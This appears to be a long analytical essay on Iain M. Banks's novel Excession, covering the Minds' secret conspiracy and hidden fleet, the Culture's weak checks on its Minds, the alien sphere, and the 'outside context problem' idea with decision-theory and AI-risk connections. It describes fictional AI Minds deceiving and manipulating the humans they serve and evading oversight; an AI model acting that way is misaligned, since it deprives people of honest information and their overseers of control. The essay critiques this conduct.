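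The conspirators wanted to bring about an emergency, while the Sleeper Service was preparing for one, which makes its secret much easier to forgive. But the two secrets may have worked together in a way that nobody intended, because a hidden fleet can't deter anyone. The Affront went to war because they thought a few hundred stolen warships might be enough to hold the Excession. They would surely have been less tempted if they had known about the fleet inside the Sleeper Service.

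### What the humans were told

Genar-Hofoen believes his mission is to steal the soul of a long-dead starship captain, according to the publisher's description of the novel on Goodreads. She had come across an earlier mystery of the same kind as the Excession. Her stored mind-state is aboard the Sleeper Service, so the story he is told gives him a good reason to go there.

In fact, the Sleeper Service had agreed to help the gang only if they brought Genar-Hofoen, because it wanted him to meet his former lover, Dajeil. People in the Culture can change sex, and each had become pregnant by the other. After he was unfaithful, she attacked him, killing the child he was carrying, and then withdrew to the ship. He had good reason to refuse to meet her, so the Minds used the burglary as a pretext to get him there.

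Ulver Seich, a young woman newly recruited by Special Circumstances, is supposed to get in his way. Kirkus Reviews calls her a spoiled brat, and Fetlińska finds her "utterly irrelevant" to the plot. Seich thinks she is a secret agent on an important job, but "irrelevant" is a fair description of that job. SelfAwarePatterns complains that the recruits' tasks don't make much sense at first. The Minds have sent one human on an errand and another to interfere with it, and neither knows enough to see why.

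Dajeil was the only passenger awake on the Sleeper Service, and she lived there for decades while the ship filled up with weapons. The ship cared about her. It had encouraged her love affair with Genar-Hofoen, blamed itself for how things turned out, and went to great lengths to arrange a reconciliation. The ship talks to her through an avatar, a humanlike body, which is distraught when she says she doesn't want to see him: "But I brought him all this way!" The ship had spent years planning the reunion for her benefit without finding out whether she wanted it.

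Fetlińska argues that the Minds look after people because they share our emotions and our love of stories, and this scene supports her. But affection didn't make the ship more open with Dajeil, and may have made it less open, because someone who is sure they're acting for your good has less reason to ask you.

None of this was unusual for Special Circumstances. Norman notes that in *The Player of Games* it hides the existence of an entire empire from most Culture citizens, and tells its recruit, the game player Gurgeh, the facts a few at a time so that he will accept the mission. A human agent with a strange assignment and half an explanation would therefore not have made anybody suspect a plot.

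Before he leaves, Gurgeh complains that individuals no longer count for anything in the Culture: "We don't matter, so we're safe." Norman thinks Gurgeh mistakes the end of heroism for the end of the individual, and that the Culture has freed people to do almost anything they like. Norman is right about private life. Genar-Hofoen can live among aliens and eventually become one. But he can't find out what the Minds are doing in the Culture's name, even when they have sent him to do it.

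### The checks that did exist

The Culture has several ways of restraining a Mind, but most of them start only when somebody finds out what it has done, so they tend to come late.

- Suspicion by other Minds worked to some extent before the harm. The sceptical Minds had their doubts early, but those doubts didn't prevent the theft at Pittance, and they became much more useful once the Killing Time had evidence. They did nothing to expose the Sleeper Service's fleet.
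- Going to look worked after the theft but before the stolen fleet reached the Excession. The Killing Time found out about Pittance this way. The Yawning Angel also looked, for much longer, and learned nothing until the Sleeper Service bolted.
- Reputation didn't work beforehand, and it helped the wrong side. A famous name could get a Mind into the gang, and the stolen warships trusted the Attitude Adjuster because it was a Culture ship. A conspirator's good name suffers only once the others know what it has done.
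- Ostracism came after the harm, if at all. Nobody can shun a conspirator they haven't identified. The Grey Area shows how weak the sanction is even against a known offender, since the ship had lost the company of its peers and carried on regardless.
- Self-exile was no help against the conspirators, who had no wish to withdraw from anything. The Sleeper Service used it as cover, because once a ship is officially odd, others stop asking what it is doing.
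- Voting didn't work at all, because hardly anyone knew that there was a decision to make.
- Conscience worked after the harm, and only under attack. The Attitude Adjuster had doubts about what it was doing, but it kept going until the Killing Time broke into its mind.

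## What the Excession does and how each party responds

The black sphere that the conspirators used as bait orbits a red giant star called Esperi and is inactive for most of the novel. The Culture already had a word for such things, "excession". OpenFiction's *The Excession*, a fan glossary, defines it as something excessively aggressive, powerful or expansionist. Simon's Book Blog gives a milder sense, "going beyond", and applies the word to any object that enters normal space from an unknown origin. If the Culture itself uses the harsher meaning, the Minds had classed the sphere as a threat while they still knew almost nothing about it.

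### What the Minds could observe

The Culture Wiki gives the sphere's diameter as 53.34 kilometres and calls it a near-perfect black body. A black body absorbs all the radiation that falls on it, so a ship that scans one gets no echo. It can still glow, but the glow depends only on its temperature, so the Minds could not use it to learn what the sphere is made of or what it contains.

Fan accounts disagree about the Excession's mass. The wiki says that it has none, as far as anyone can tell, and that it doesn't warp space-time, so it first looked like some kind of projection. TV Tropes says that it has mass but doesn't warp space-time. The second version is harder to accept, because in general relativity mass always bends space-time, though a massless object the size of a small county is almost as hard to accept.

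The Minds care most about the sphere's connection to the energy grid. In Banks's invented physics, this grid separates our universe from its neighbours, and starships draw on it to travel faster than light. A ship can reach the grid through either of two regions of hyperspace, infraspace and ultraspace. The Excession connects through both at once, which SciFi Mind calls unheard of.

Banks explained what this meant years later, in SFX's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, when a reader asked whether the Excession came from a larger and older universe. He compared the universes to the layers of an expanding onion. Big Bangs go off continually at the centre, and each one produces a new layer. The layers grow as they move outwards, so a traveller who could move between them would find a smaller, younger universe one layer down and a larger, older one a layer up. An energy grid lies between each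 pair of neighbouring layers.

In this scheme, the Excession is "a symptom of something that can travel between layers". The Culture can't do this, and as far as anyone knows, neither can any other species. Banks said the Sublimed, who have left the material universe, might be able to, "but they're not telling". He also admitted that his cosmology made less sense the more physicists learned.

A civilisation that could move between layers would never have to die with its own universe, because it could always leave for a younger one. Simon's Book Blog lists more immediate benefits that the parties had in mind, including instantaneous travel and weapons that could subvert Minds. Nobody knew whether the sphere offered any of these things, but the possibility made it very hard to let someone else have it.

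### The Problem Child

The Culture had seen something like this once before, about two and a half thousand years earlier. The Culture Wiki's *Problem Child* describes an early exploration ship of that name, which found the ember of a star that seemed to be about a trillion years old. A black-body sphere fifty kilometres across was orbiting it. The ship's sensors couldn't penetrate the sphere, which showed no sign of life. Then the ship developed an engine fault and had to leave. It left satellites and sensor platforms to keep watch, but a second expedition three years later found no star, sphere or satellites.

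Banks's official website describes the star as "fifty times older than the universe itself". For a trillion-year-old star, this implies a universe about twenty billion years old, near the top of the range that astronomers considered plausible in the mid-1990s. With the modern figure of 13.8 billion, the star would be about seventy times older than the universe. The impossible age was strictly the star's. The sphere seemed older than the universe because it was found with that star, and it was orbiting a different one when it came back.

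The Problem Child found its results so embarrassing that it never filed a full report. Investigators later concluded that the engine fault had been an attack. Over the next seventy years, the ship left Contact and then the Culture, and eventually Special Circumstances lost track of it. Its drones joined a group mind and stopped talking to anyone else. About half of its human crew chose to die and the other half chose to live forever. Both choices are unusual in a society where most people live for a few centuries and then die. Within a hundred years, nearly all of those who had chosen to live forever were dead too.

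Investigators examined the survivors thoroughly and found nothing. Much later, others used better instruments to examine the remains of a few crew members and found "possible discrepancies" in the fine structure of their brains. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few people on one ship, but it is hard to explain a whole crew behaving so strangely by chance. The sphere may well have changed the minds that tried to study it.

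None of this helped much when the sphere returned. The best data had disappeared with the ship that had been too embarrassed to share them. The Culture had an old anecdote and one known witness, the ship's former captain, whose stored mind-state was aboard the Sleeper Service.

### The Elench make contact

The Zetetic Elench were the first to find the sphere at Esperi. They had split from the Culture about fifteen hundred years earlier and matched it in technology, but the two disagreed about the purpose of exploration. Contact tends to make other societies more like the Culture, whereas the Elench travel in the hope that what they meet will change them, assuming they will survive the change and be glad of it.

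The sphere, or something acting for it, overwhelmed their ship, the Peace Makes Plenty, soon after the ship found the sphere. Banks shows the attack through one of the ship's drones, which is trying to escape as the ship and the drone's twin hunt it through the corridors. In an extract from the first chapter that KarlMrax posted on GitHub, a blast of plasma fire hits the drone. Its protective fields reflect some of the light, but the rest heats it white-hot and starts to destroy its components. The light also carries information that the drone's mind can't help registering, and the mind "finally caved in under the force of the alien purpose encoded within".

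The drone survives in a reduced form because it has a cruder electronic backup. The backup goes on thinking while something powerful and angry rages behind insulation in the drone's original mind. The backup compares this to having a noisy neighbour. The captured ship then calls it and politely explains that it isn't much concerned about the twin's escape, since the drone was only trying to get away "rather than find a novel method of attacking us".

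This explains the Minds' fear of the sphere better than its physical properties do. Although they could learn nothing from it, it could implant a purpose in a mind that had only seen a flash of light. A machine that takes in everything around it has no obvious way to look away from something dangerous, as a person can.

The twin escaped with a secret copy of the drone's mind-state. It then ran into an Affront warship, the Furious Purpose, which fired on it. Before destroying itself, the twin used a laser to burn a message into the warship's hull. TV Tropes notes that the Affront, out of pride, set their ships' self-repair systems to leave battle scars visible, so they were unlikely to remove the message.

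More Elench ships came. According to Philip R. Banks's fan page *Excession*, they made contact with the sphere, and it overwhelmed them much as it had the first ship. The Elench had only one earlier attempt to go by, and people who travel in order to be changed can't easily say in advance which changes would be disastrous, so repeating the approach may have been less reckless than it seems.

### The Culture watches

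The first Culture ship to arrive, the Fate Amenable to Change, hailed the sphere, got no reply and began to watch it. Meanwhile, the Interesting Times Gang sent for more ships. There is a good argument for this caution with an unknown object, because a mistake in contacting it might be irreversible, while the Culture can always stop watching and try something else. The policy depends on the sphere staying quiet and everyone else waiting too.

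Neither assumption held. The Fate Amenable to Change had to watch as the Elench went in. Banks writes that if it had been human, it would have put a hand over its eyes. When the sphere took the Elench ships, the Fate Amenable to Change tried to run. According to Philip R. Banks, the sphere first held it still and then moved it about thirty light years away, by means nobody could identify. The sphere also set up a barrier zone around itself, in which the engines of any ship heading inwards gradually failed.

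The watcher fared far better than the Elench, keeping its mind and its hull. But it had learned little, and its patience hadn't prevented the contact it was trying to avoid. This was to be expected with several groups around the same object, because one party's caution can't prevent contact unless the others are cautious too. As an invented example, if five parties decided independently and each had a ninety per cent chance of keeping its distance, the chance that all five would do so would be only about fifty-nine per cent.

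### The Affront and the barrier

The Affront treated the sphere as territory that belonged to whoever got there first with enough guns. They knew no more about it than anyone else, but didn't think they needed to know more.

The barrier zone makes their plan look even worse. If ships lost power as they approached, the stolen fleet would probably have drifted to a halt well short of the sphere, even if the Culture had sent no one to stop it. The Culture feared that the Affront would seize the Excession, and the Affront risked everything to do so, but it's doubtful that any of them could have.

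The conspirators needed to know less about the Excession than any other party did. Their scheme depended on the Affront believing that the sphere was worth a war and could be won, so any sufficiently valuable mystery would have worked. But they did count on the sphere staying still, as it had so far.

### The wave

When the Sleeper Service released its hidden fleet, the stolen armada surrendered, so the move fully succeeded against the Affront. But the sphere faced a vast ship rushing towards it with one of the largest fleets the Culture had ever assembled, and nothing in the approach showed that the fleet was meant for the Affront.

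The Excession sent a wave through hyperspace, aimed at the Sleeper Service and strong enough to destroy it. Dajeil and Genar-Hofoen, who had just met again after forty years, were both aboard. The ship had no weapon that could help and couldn't get out of the way. In desperation, it transmitted a complete copy of its mind-state into the Excession. The wave stopped short and withdrew, and soon afterwards the Excession vanished.

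Philip R. Banks says that the sphere spared the ship "for reasons not entirely clear". The most likely reason is that the copy showed what the ship was and what it wanted, which its approach had badly misrepresented. A ship can lie in a message, but a complete mind-state includes the thoughts behind the message. The Sleeper Service had volunteered its entire mind-state, in a society that considers reading another mind the worst of bad manners. The timing makes coincidence unlikely, though the novel never settles the matter.

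All The Tropes' *The Culture/Excession/YMMV* proposes a more general rule, that the Excession talks only in private, one to one, and that forcing a conversation on it ends badly. It suggests that the Grey Area, the ship that reads brains, may have been the only one to work this out. The theory would fit the Sleeper Service's success, but the Peace Makes Plenty was also alone when it met the Excession, and it fared about as badly as any ship in the book.

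The sphere's responses didn't always match its visitors' behavior. It moved the watcher aside and attacked the ship that charged at it, but in one of the earliest encounters, the Problem Child had only looked and was left with a sabotaged engine and a ruined crew. With so few encounters, each involving a different ship and a different approach, even a Mind couldn't have worked out the rules in time.

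### The Excession's report

The epilogue is a short message from the Excession to its unseen colleagues. The sphere is sentient. It serves as a bridge for processions of beings who travel between universes, and it also assesses whether the species it meets are ready to learn about the existence beyond their own universe. It was assessing everyone at Esperi while they tried to examine it. It reports that it has moved elsewhere because its presence was causing conflict, and that the locals' reaction shows they aren't ready for further contact.

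The sphere also adopts "the Excession" as its name, a label the Culture reserves for dangerous things. The Affront had likewise adopted an insult from other species as their name, and the comparison is unflattering to the sphere.

Some readers were disappointed by the ending, for nearly opposite reasons. Philip R. Banks thinks it explains too much, because the clues to the sphere's purpose were already in the story. To him, the epilogue reads like an afterthought for less attentive readers, perhaps added at an editor's request. A reviewer signed M.R., in *Iain M. Banks's Excession*, thinks the ending lacks imagination. M.R. complains that Iain M. Banks had a chance to show the Minds facing something as far beyond them as they are beyond a caveman, but came up with missing punctuation, the language of a bureaucrat and a plot from old monster films in which "the gods inspect us and find us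 wanting".

The bureaucratic tone is better than M.R. allows, because it shows that the judge writes like an official reporting an accident that happened to somebody else. The Excession concedes that its first meeting with the Peace Makes Plenty didn't go as it would have wished, then adds, "i assert hereby it fell within acceptable parameters". The Elench crew, one of whom is shouting somewhere in the dark in the extract on Worlds Without End, might not have found the outcome acceptable.

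The Excession also based its verdict on thin evidence. It met a few dozen ships at most before the fleets arrived, never told anyone that it was assessing them, and took over several of the minds that tried to talk to it. Some of the fear it observed was a reasonable response to what it had done. But it was right about the conflict, because the parties began scheming over who would control it before anyone knew what it was, and it hadn't made them do that.

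### Did reason fail the Minds, or did they fail each other?

Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, a scholar of international relations, offered an ambitious interpretation of these events in a tribute on the blog Duck of Minerva the day after Banks died. He thought that in *Excession*, his favourite of the novels, the Culture's responses to the sphere "range from the sublime to the ridiculous" because the encounter shatters its brash self-confidence. In his reading, the Minds come up against their own limits and those of "instrumental, scientific reason itself". Someone using instrumental reason works out the best means to a given end, and treats whatever they meet as something to measure, predict and use.

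The idea is part of Jackson's larger argument about liberal power. He sees the Culture as an idealised version of our own liberal societies, strong enough to meddle wherever it likes and always tempted to use illiberal means. When its interventions go wrong, as in *Look to Windward*, he blames its failure to account for supposedly irrational things such as religion. The earlier *Outside Context Problems* (Jackson and Heilman, 2008) takes its title from Banks's phrase and includes "Liberalism and the Other" in its subtitle. The Other in most of the Culture books is a weaker society that the Culture hopes to improve, but in *Excession* the Culture is the weaker party. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 5* gives the novel's question as "what if the Culture met a race even more advanced than itself?"

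Jackson is right that the Minds fail to understand the sphere. All their instruments fail, and they end up knowing little more about it than they did at the start. The Sleeper Service's escape also partly supports him, since the ship survived by letting the sphere read it after everyone's attempts to read the sphere had failed. But it did so for an instrumental reason, to avoid destruction.

The Elench are harder to reconcile with his reading. Only they didn't approach the sphere as something to use or control. They hoped to learn from it and be changed by it, and they lost more than the ships that kept their distance and took measurements. If the limits of instrumental reason were the whole problem, the Elench should have done better than the Culture.

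The Culture soon regains its self-confidence. The sphere badly frightens a few ships, but the conspirators press on with their war as though it were only background. According to TV Tropes, things afterwards continue much as usual. M.R. complains about this, having wanted the sphere to split the Culture wide open.

The Minds also failed to cooperate, and this did more damage than their failure to understand the sphere. If they had trusted one another completely and shared everything they knew, they still wouldn't have understood it, but no stolen fleet would have raced towards it and no second fleet would have gone to meet the first. The Excession says that it left because of the conflict, so it might have stayed longer. If they had understood exactly what it was but trusted one another no more than they did, they would have had even more reason to hide it, fight over it and get there first,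 because they would have known it was a route to other universes.

The two failures did make each other worse. If the Minds had known that the sphere couldn't be captured, they could have let the Affront try. Because they didn't know, they had to plan for the possibility that whoever reached it first could subvert every Mind in the Culture, and that fear can justify almost any amount of secrecy. Still, they chose to be secretive, even though their ignorance was nobody's fault. The Anticipation of a New Lover's Arrival knew no more about the sphere than its colleagues, but it could already see that they were behaving badly.

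## What an outside context problem is

An outside context problem, or OCP, is an event that a civilisation's existing ideas gave it no way to anticipate, and that usually ends it. The sphere at Esperi is the Minds' own example. Banks's narrator introduces the term by joking that most civilisations meet such a problem just once, in much the same way "a sentence encountered a full stop". The illustration that follows is more down-to-earth than the sphere and far better known.

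The narrator asks you to imagine that you belong to a tribe on a large, fertile island. You have tamed the land and invented writing or the wheel. Your neighbours are cooperative or enslaved, so they give no trouble, and you have enough spare labour to build temples to yourselves. Then a lump of iron with no sails steams into the bay. Men with odd-looking sticks come ashore and tell you that they have discovered you, that you now belong to an Emperor who is fond of "presents called tax", and that their holy men would like to talk to your priests.

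The tribe is doing well by its own standards, so it has little reason to look for what it has missed. The ship is also unlike anything the islanders have imagined. They know about war and conquest, but only as the winners, and they have no idea of steam power, firearms or a ruler who can claim an island he has never seen. Banks uses words the islanders might use themselves, calling guns sticks and tax a kind of present. If passing traders had described steamships a generation earlier, the tribe might still have lost the island, but it would have known that such ships existed.

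The gap in power matters just as much. If the same ship had run aground with a half-dead crew, it would have astonished the islanders without threatening them, and they could have studied the wreck at leisure. A civilisation usually encounters only one OCP because few survive it intact enough to face another, though the Culture is among those that do.

Eruditorum Press points out that science fiction almost always tells such meetings from the stronger side's point of view, with talk of "first contact" and of the Prime Directive, *Star Trek*'s rule against interfering with less advanced societies. Banks takes the islanders' point of view. To the ship's captain, the landing is ordinary, and the captain may have made several like it. An OCP is therefore always a problem for someone in particular. The islanders' enslaved neighbours may once have faced a smaller version of it when the tribe's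 own boats arrived.

### The battleship in *Civilization*

Banks took the idea partly from a computer game. In Sid Meier's *Civilization* (1991), each player starts with a band of settlers and builds an empire in competition with others. Reactor's *On Iain M. Banks and the Video Game that Inspired Excession* (2015) quotes Banks telling SFX that you are getting along well when "this great battleship comes steaming in", and you realise that your wooden sailing ships will never be able to deal with it. He deleted the game when he started the novel. A year later, he still included Meier in a list of favourites and influences he gave his publisher, which is printed in SFFWorld's *Interview with Iain M. Banks*.

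The game models the gap in power better than the surprise. A player who has finished it before may be behind, with only wooden ships, but still knows that battleships exist and which discoveries lead to them. To turn the game into the island example, Banks had to take the view of the people inside it, who don't know what can be discovered. They also can't start again, whereas the Reactor article describes its writer reluctantly restarting whenever ships full of men with guns met his swords and spears.

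### Uncertainty, unknown unknowns and black swans

Three better-known terms for what people can't predict sound like other names for the same thing, but each covers cases that Banks's term doesn't.

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed calling the chances people can measure "risk" and keeping "uncertainty" for those they can't. Some risks, such as the odds on a fair die, can be calculated from first principles. The chance that a building will burn can't be, but an insurer with records of enough buildings can count how many do. Champagne makers lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting and treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The decision is too unusual for statistics to help, so he makes an estimate and then judges how far to trust it.

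That manufacturer faces Knight's uncertainty but not an OCP. He can't measure the chance that the expansion will fail, but he can picture the unsold goods and the debts if it does. The islanders can't picture the steamship at all. Knight saw that people in unique cases rely on their record of good judgement, but this would give the islanders little help. A chief who has been right about the rain for thirty years has good reason to trust his judgement about rain, but not about steamships.

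Donald Rumsfeld's "unknown unknowns" come closer. As American defence secretary in 2002, he told reporters that besides the things we know we don't know, there are "the ones we don't know we don't know". In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown America has experienced. He first heard a variant of the phrase from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when they served together on a commission on missile threats. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers were treating a lack of evidence for a weapon as evidence that it didn't exist.

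But an unknown unknown can be trivial. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) borrow an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who was planning a house and didn't foresee that city regulations might stop him putting the driveway where he wanted it. Hart didn't know he was overlooking anything. But the problem affected only the driveway, and he already understood cities, regulations and driveways, so one letter from the city could have explained it.

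Nassim Nicholas Taleb defines a "black swan" in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as though they could have predicted it. Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, as it does with an OCP. Taleb says that the September 11 attacks were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Unlike an OCP, a black swan can be welcome, and he counts most scientific discoveries among them.

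One of Taleb's thought experiments shows a further difference. He imagines a legislator who makes every airline fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors by 10 September 2001. The attacks never happen, and the legislator retires unthanked. Taleb concludes from such cases that "What you know cannot really hurt you." This is plausible when an event does its damage through surprise and a simple precaution would have stopped it. The islanders had no such precaution available. Even if a prophet had described the steamship to them a year in advance, so that they could conceive of it, they would probably still have lost the island.

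### Why standard models leave no room for it

Economists and logicians have a precise theory of the missing idea, though not of the gap in power. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than of information. Someone facing risk can think of every relevant possibility and give each a probability. Someone facing ambiguity can think of them all but has trouble giving them probabilities. An unaware person can't think of them all.

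This turns out to be hard to write down. The standard way to model knowledge starts with a state space, Ω, which is a list of every way the world might be. An event E is a set of states, so "a raid" means all the states in which a raid happens. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows that E has happened, and U(E) is the set in which the person is unaware of E. The sign ¬ means "not", ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∅ is the empty set. Schipper's version of the 1998 result uses four conditions:

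- Plausibility: if you are unaware of E, you don't know E, and you don't know that you don't know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- KU introspection: you never know that you are unaware of that particular event, so K(U(E)) = ∅.
- AU reflection: if you are unaware of E, you are also unaware of being unaware of it, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
- Necessitation: you know anything that is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω.

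Each of these looks harmless, but together they imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose that in some state the islanders are unaware of steamships. By AU reflection, they are also unaware of their unawareness. By plausibility, they then don't know that they don't know they are unaware. But by KU introspection, there is no state in which they know they are unaware of steamships. Necessitation means that they know whatever is true in every state on the list, so they do know that they don't know they are unaware. This is a contradiction, so there can be no state in which the islanders are unaware of steamships.

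The problem arises from giving the islanders the modeller's list of possible states. To know everything that is true in every state on the list, they must understand the whole list, so nothing on it can be entirely outside their ideas. Dekel and colleagues state the intuition that a person who is unaware of some possibility "must not fully understand the state space".

Dekel and colleagues also use a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story to show what goes wrong with an earlier attempt to get round this. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at dogs. One night, both animals are silent. Holmes deduces that nobody came, while Watson notices nothing and still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody might have come. Watson doesn't know that there was a human intruder and doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness. But when they apply the definition again, it implies that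 Watson is aware that he is unaware of a human intruder. They accept that Watson might know he is missing something, but find it unreasonable that he should know exactly what.

Later models let different people have different lists. Schipper describes one approach that arranges several state spaces from the poorest to the richest. In Banks's island example, the tribe's list might contain droughts, raids and storms, while the captain's also contains the steamship. The captain can represent that the tribe's list is shorter, but the tribe can't. This approach fits the example rather well, because the landing is routine for the captain but inconceivable to the tribe.

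Rathke (2023) disputes the 1998 result in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, arguing that a person who is really unaware of something violates necessitation, so economists shouldn't use necessitation to refute the standard model. Rathke proposes a revised condition that allows for unawareness. This dispute makes less difference for the islanders than one might expect, because both repairs give up the assumption that they know everything true across the modeller's full list.

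### What to believe once the ship is in the bay

Once the ship arrives, the tribe's list has a new entry and its beliefs have to make room. The usual method, Bayesian updating, is no help here, because it only moves probability around among possibilities already on the list. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation called "reverse Bayesianism". *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives it as a condition on ratios. If π₀ is a person's probability before the discovery and π₁ the probability after it, then for any two events E and F that the person already had in mind,

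π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the islanders expect exactly one disaster next year. When the steamship appears, they decide that conquest has a probability of 0.4. The old dangers now share the remaining 0.6 in their old proportions:

| Danger | Before the ship | After the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Raid | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Storm | 0.20 | 0.12 |
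| Conquest by steamship | not on the list | 0.40 |

The probabilities of drought and raids are still in the ratio of five to three. If the ship left for good and the tribe ruled out conquest, ordinary Bayesian updating would divide each of these probabilities by 0.6 and restore the original numbers, so in this sense the rule is Bayesian updating in reverse.

The tribe's decision depends on the 0.4 for conquest, which doesn't come from the rule. If the tribe had chosen 0.1, the other figures would be 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. If it had chosen 0.9, they would be 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Both choices keep the ratios intact, but the tribe would carry on storing water at 0.1 and move its children inland at 0.9.

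The tribe has no records of earlier steamships from which to calculate the probability of conquest. It could estimate a high probability from what it did to its own weaker neighbours, but Knight's manufacturer makes the same kind of estimate. Once the islanders can argue about the probability of conquest, they are aware of the possibility and face an ordinary case of Knight's uncertainty.

The old ratios may also need to change. A gunboat in the bay might frighten off raiders, which should make a raid less likely compared with a drought. *Unforeseen Evidence* therefore adds a step of ordinary updating on whatever the discovery reveals about the old possibilities. The result matches reverse Bayesianism only when that step changes nothing. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) departs further from reverse Bayesianism, because people who make a discovery also learn something about their own unawareness.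 A tribe that sees its first steamship, for example, should consider that there may be other things it hasn't imagined.

It also matters who made the tribe aware of the Emperor. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers the objection that another party may have widened someone's view of the possibilities for its own purposes. The captain chooses what to tell the tribe about the Emperor, and he can mention the presents but leave out the plantations. The tribe should therefore ask what he gains by telling them before they revise their beliefs to fit his story.

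The tribe would have done better to expect some discovery from the start. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), the 2013 theory left out beliefs about becoming aware of something new, though Karni and Vierø added them later. One way to include them is to set aside some probability for what *Unforeseen Evidence* calls "that which is not yet understood", and divide it up as discoveries come in. If the tribe had set aside 0.1, their original figures would have been 0.45 for drought, 0.27 for a raid and 0.18 for a storm. The steamship would get its probability out of the 0.1, and could rise above 0.1 only through evidence, such as armed men on the beach. This partly explains where the 0.4 could come from. But somebody still has to justify the 0.1, and a long record of droughts doesn't help with that.

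### Naming one in advance

In 1997, Banks's publisher asked him where humanity's next OCP would come from. He suggested a comet strike, the Internet becoming sentient, or contact with aliens who would treat us more roughly than the Culture would. He added that any OCP that did turn up would almost certainly be "none of the above and a complete surprise".

The second half of this answer is nearly true by definition. If you can describe an event well enough to put it on a list, it isn't completely outside your ideas. KU introspection is the same point in symbols. Banks could know that he had missed something, but not that he had missed that particular thing. On this strict reading, anyone can predict that there will be an OCP but never which one.

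But people can name something they barely understand. Suppose the islanders have an old story about gods who will one day come from the sea. In a sense, they have predicted the steamship, but the story doesn't prepare them for rifles or taxes, and it could leave them worse off if they greet the crew as gods. A better test of whether the ship was within their ideas is whether they understood enough to do something useful about it.

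This test gives different results for Banks's own candidates. A comet strike could end a civilisation without being an OCP, because astronomers can calculate its orbit and estimate the force of the impact. Hostile aliens are much closer to the gods from the sea, since we have plenty of stories about them but no facts. A sentient Internet might or might not be an OCP, depending on how much people understood about it before they met it.

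If a vague idea doesn't count as anticipation, as in this looser reading, people can call almost any large and poorly understood danger an OCP, and the term loses much of its meaning. But the strict reading makes the term useless for discussing any particular danger in advance, because naming the danger disqualifies it. The looser reading seems preferable, provided that whoever uses the term says which ideas are missing and who lacks them. Whether a danger is an OCP can change quickly. If refugees reach the next island with an accurate account of the ship, the ship is no longer an OCP there, though it is just as dangerous.

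### Preparing for something nobody can name

A society can prepare for OCPs in general without knowing what the next one will be. HiLobrow describes the Interesting Times Gang as a group with this task, though its members' conduct over the sphere does little to support the idea. Taleb recommends putting less effort into improving predictions and more into surviving when they fail. He warns that after the First World War, the French built the Maginot Line along the route of the previous German invasion, and Hitler went round it. In Taleb's view, they had learned from history "with too much precision".

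The islanders could start by shifting some of the labour they spend on temples to storing food, building spare boats and keeping people free to deal with emergencies. These precautions would be useful in a drought or a storm, so people could support them without believing in steamships. That matters because precautions are unpopular when nobody can see what they prevented, and Taleb expects voters to throw his far-sighted legislator out of office. However, the Emperor's men could tax the stored food.

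Dispersal can help too. If the tribe spreads over three islands and a steamship has an independent, even chance of finding each one, the chance of losing all three is one in eight. But a captain who finds one island may hear about the others there, so the real chance could be close to one in two. Dispersal works better against storms, because hitting one island doesn't lead a storm to the others.

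Once the ship has arrived, the tribe should favour choices it can reverse. It can trade with the crew for a week and then stop, but it can't easily undo a massacre of the landing party or an oath of loyalty to the Emperor. Rumsfeld similarly values being "prepared and agile enough to adjust course" when something new comes to light. A week of trading would give the islanders time to find out what the sticks do, but it would also give the captain time to send for more ships.

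None of these measures works in every case. Stored food helps only if the survivors are free to eat it, dispersal only if distance offers some protection, and delay only if the newcomers are willing to wait. The measures cover many more cases than the Maginot Line did, but an event the tribe has no concept of could defeat any of them. They help most when the gap in power is large but not overwhelming. A well-fed tribe on three islands that hasn't sworn loyalty to anyone may be able to bargain with the captain if he has one ship, little coal and a long voyage home, but probably not if he has a fleet behind him.

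## How the phrase entered writing on strategy and AI risk

According to Eruditorum Press, "outside context problem" is the novel's most enduring contribution to the wider culture, and the passage about the islanders may be the most quoted paragraph of Banks's career. But most of the uses with a known author and date come from people writing about Banks. Some web pages call the phrase a term of art in strategy and AI governance without citing anyone who uses it that way, and dated examples from defence, intelligence, cyber security, pandemic planning and AI safety are hard to find. People in those fields may well use it in conversation, newsletters and forum comments, which a search can easily miss, but without examples it would be wrong to call the phrase established vocabulary there.

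The phrase "outside context problem" is so unusual that anyone who uses it probably got it from Banks, directly or indirectly, whether or not they credit him. But the idea that a disaster can fall outside everyone's plans is much older than the novel, and many writers have arrived at it independently.

### Writers who credit Banks

Banks was among the first to apply the phrase to the real world. His 1997 list of candidates for humanity's next outside context problem began with a comet strike, which astronomers already understood quite well. Within a year of the book's publication, Banks himself was helping to loosen the phrase's meaning.

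Jackson and Heilman brought the phrase into international relations in 2008, as the title of their chapter in Donald Hassler and Clyde Wilcox's collection *New Boundaries in Political Science Fiction*. Jackson is a professor of international studies and has twice been president of the northeastern branch of the International Studies Association, so the phrase had a prominent user in a field that studies war and diplomacy. The chapter is about Banks's fiction, however. Its title makes the phrase plural, which, with a subtitle about liberalism, suggests that such problems recur whenever a liberal society meets people who don't share its assumptions.

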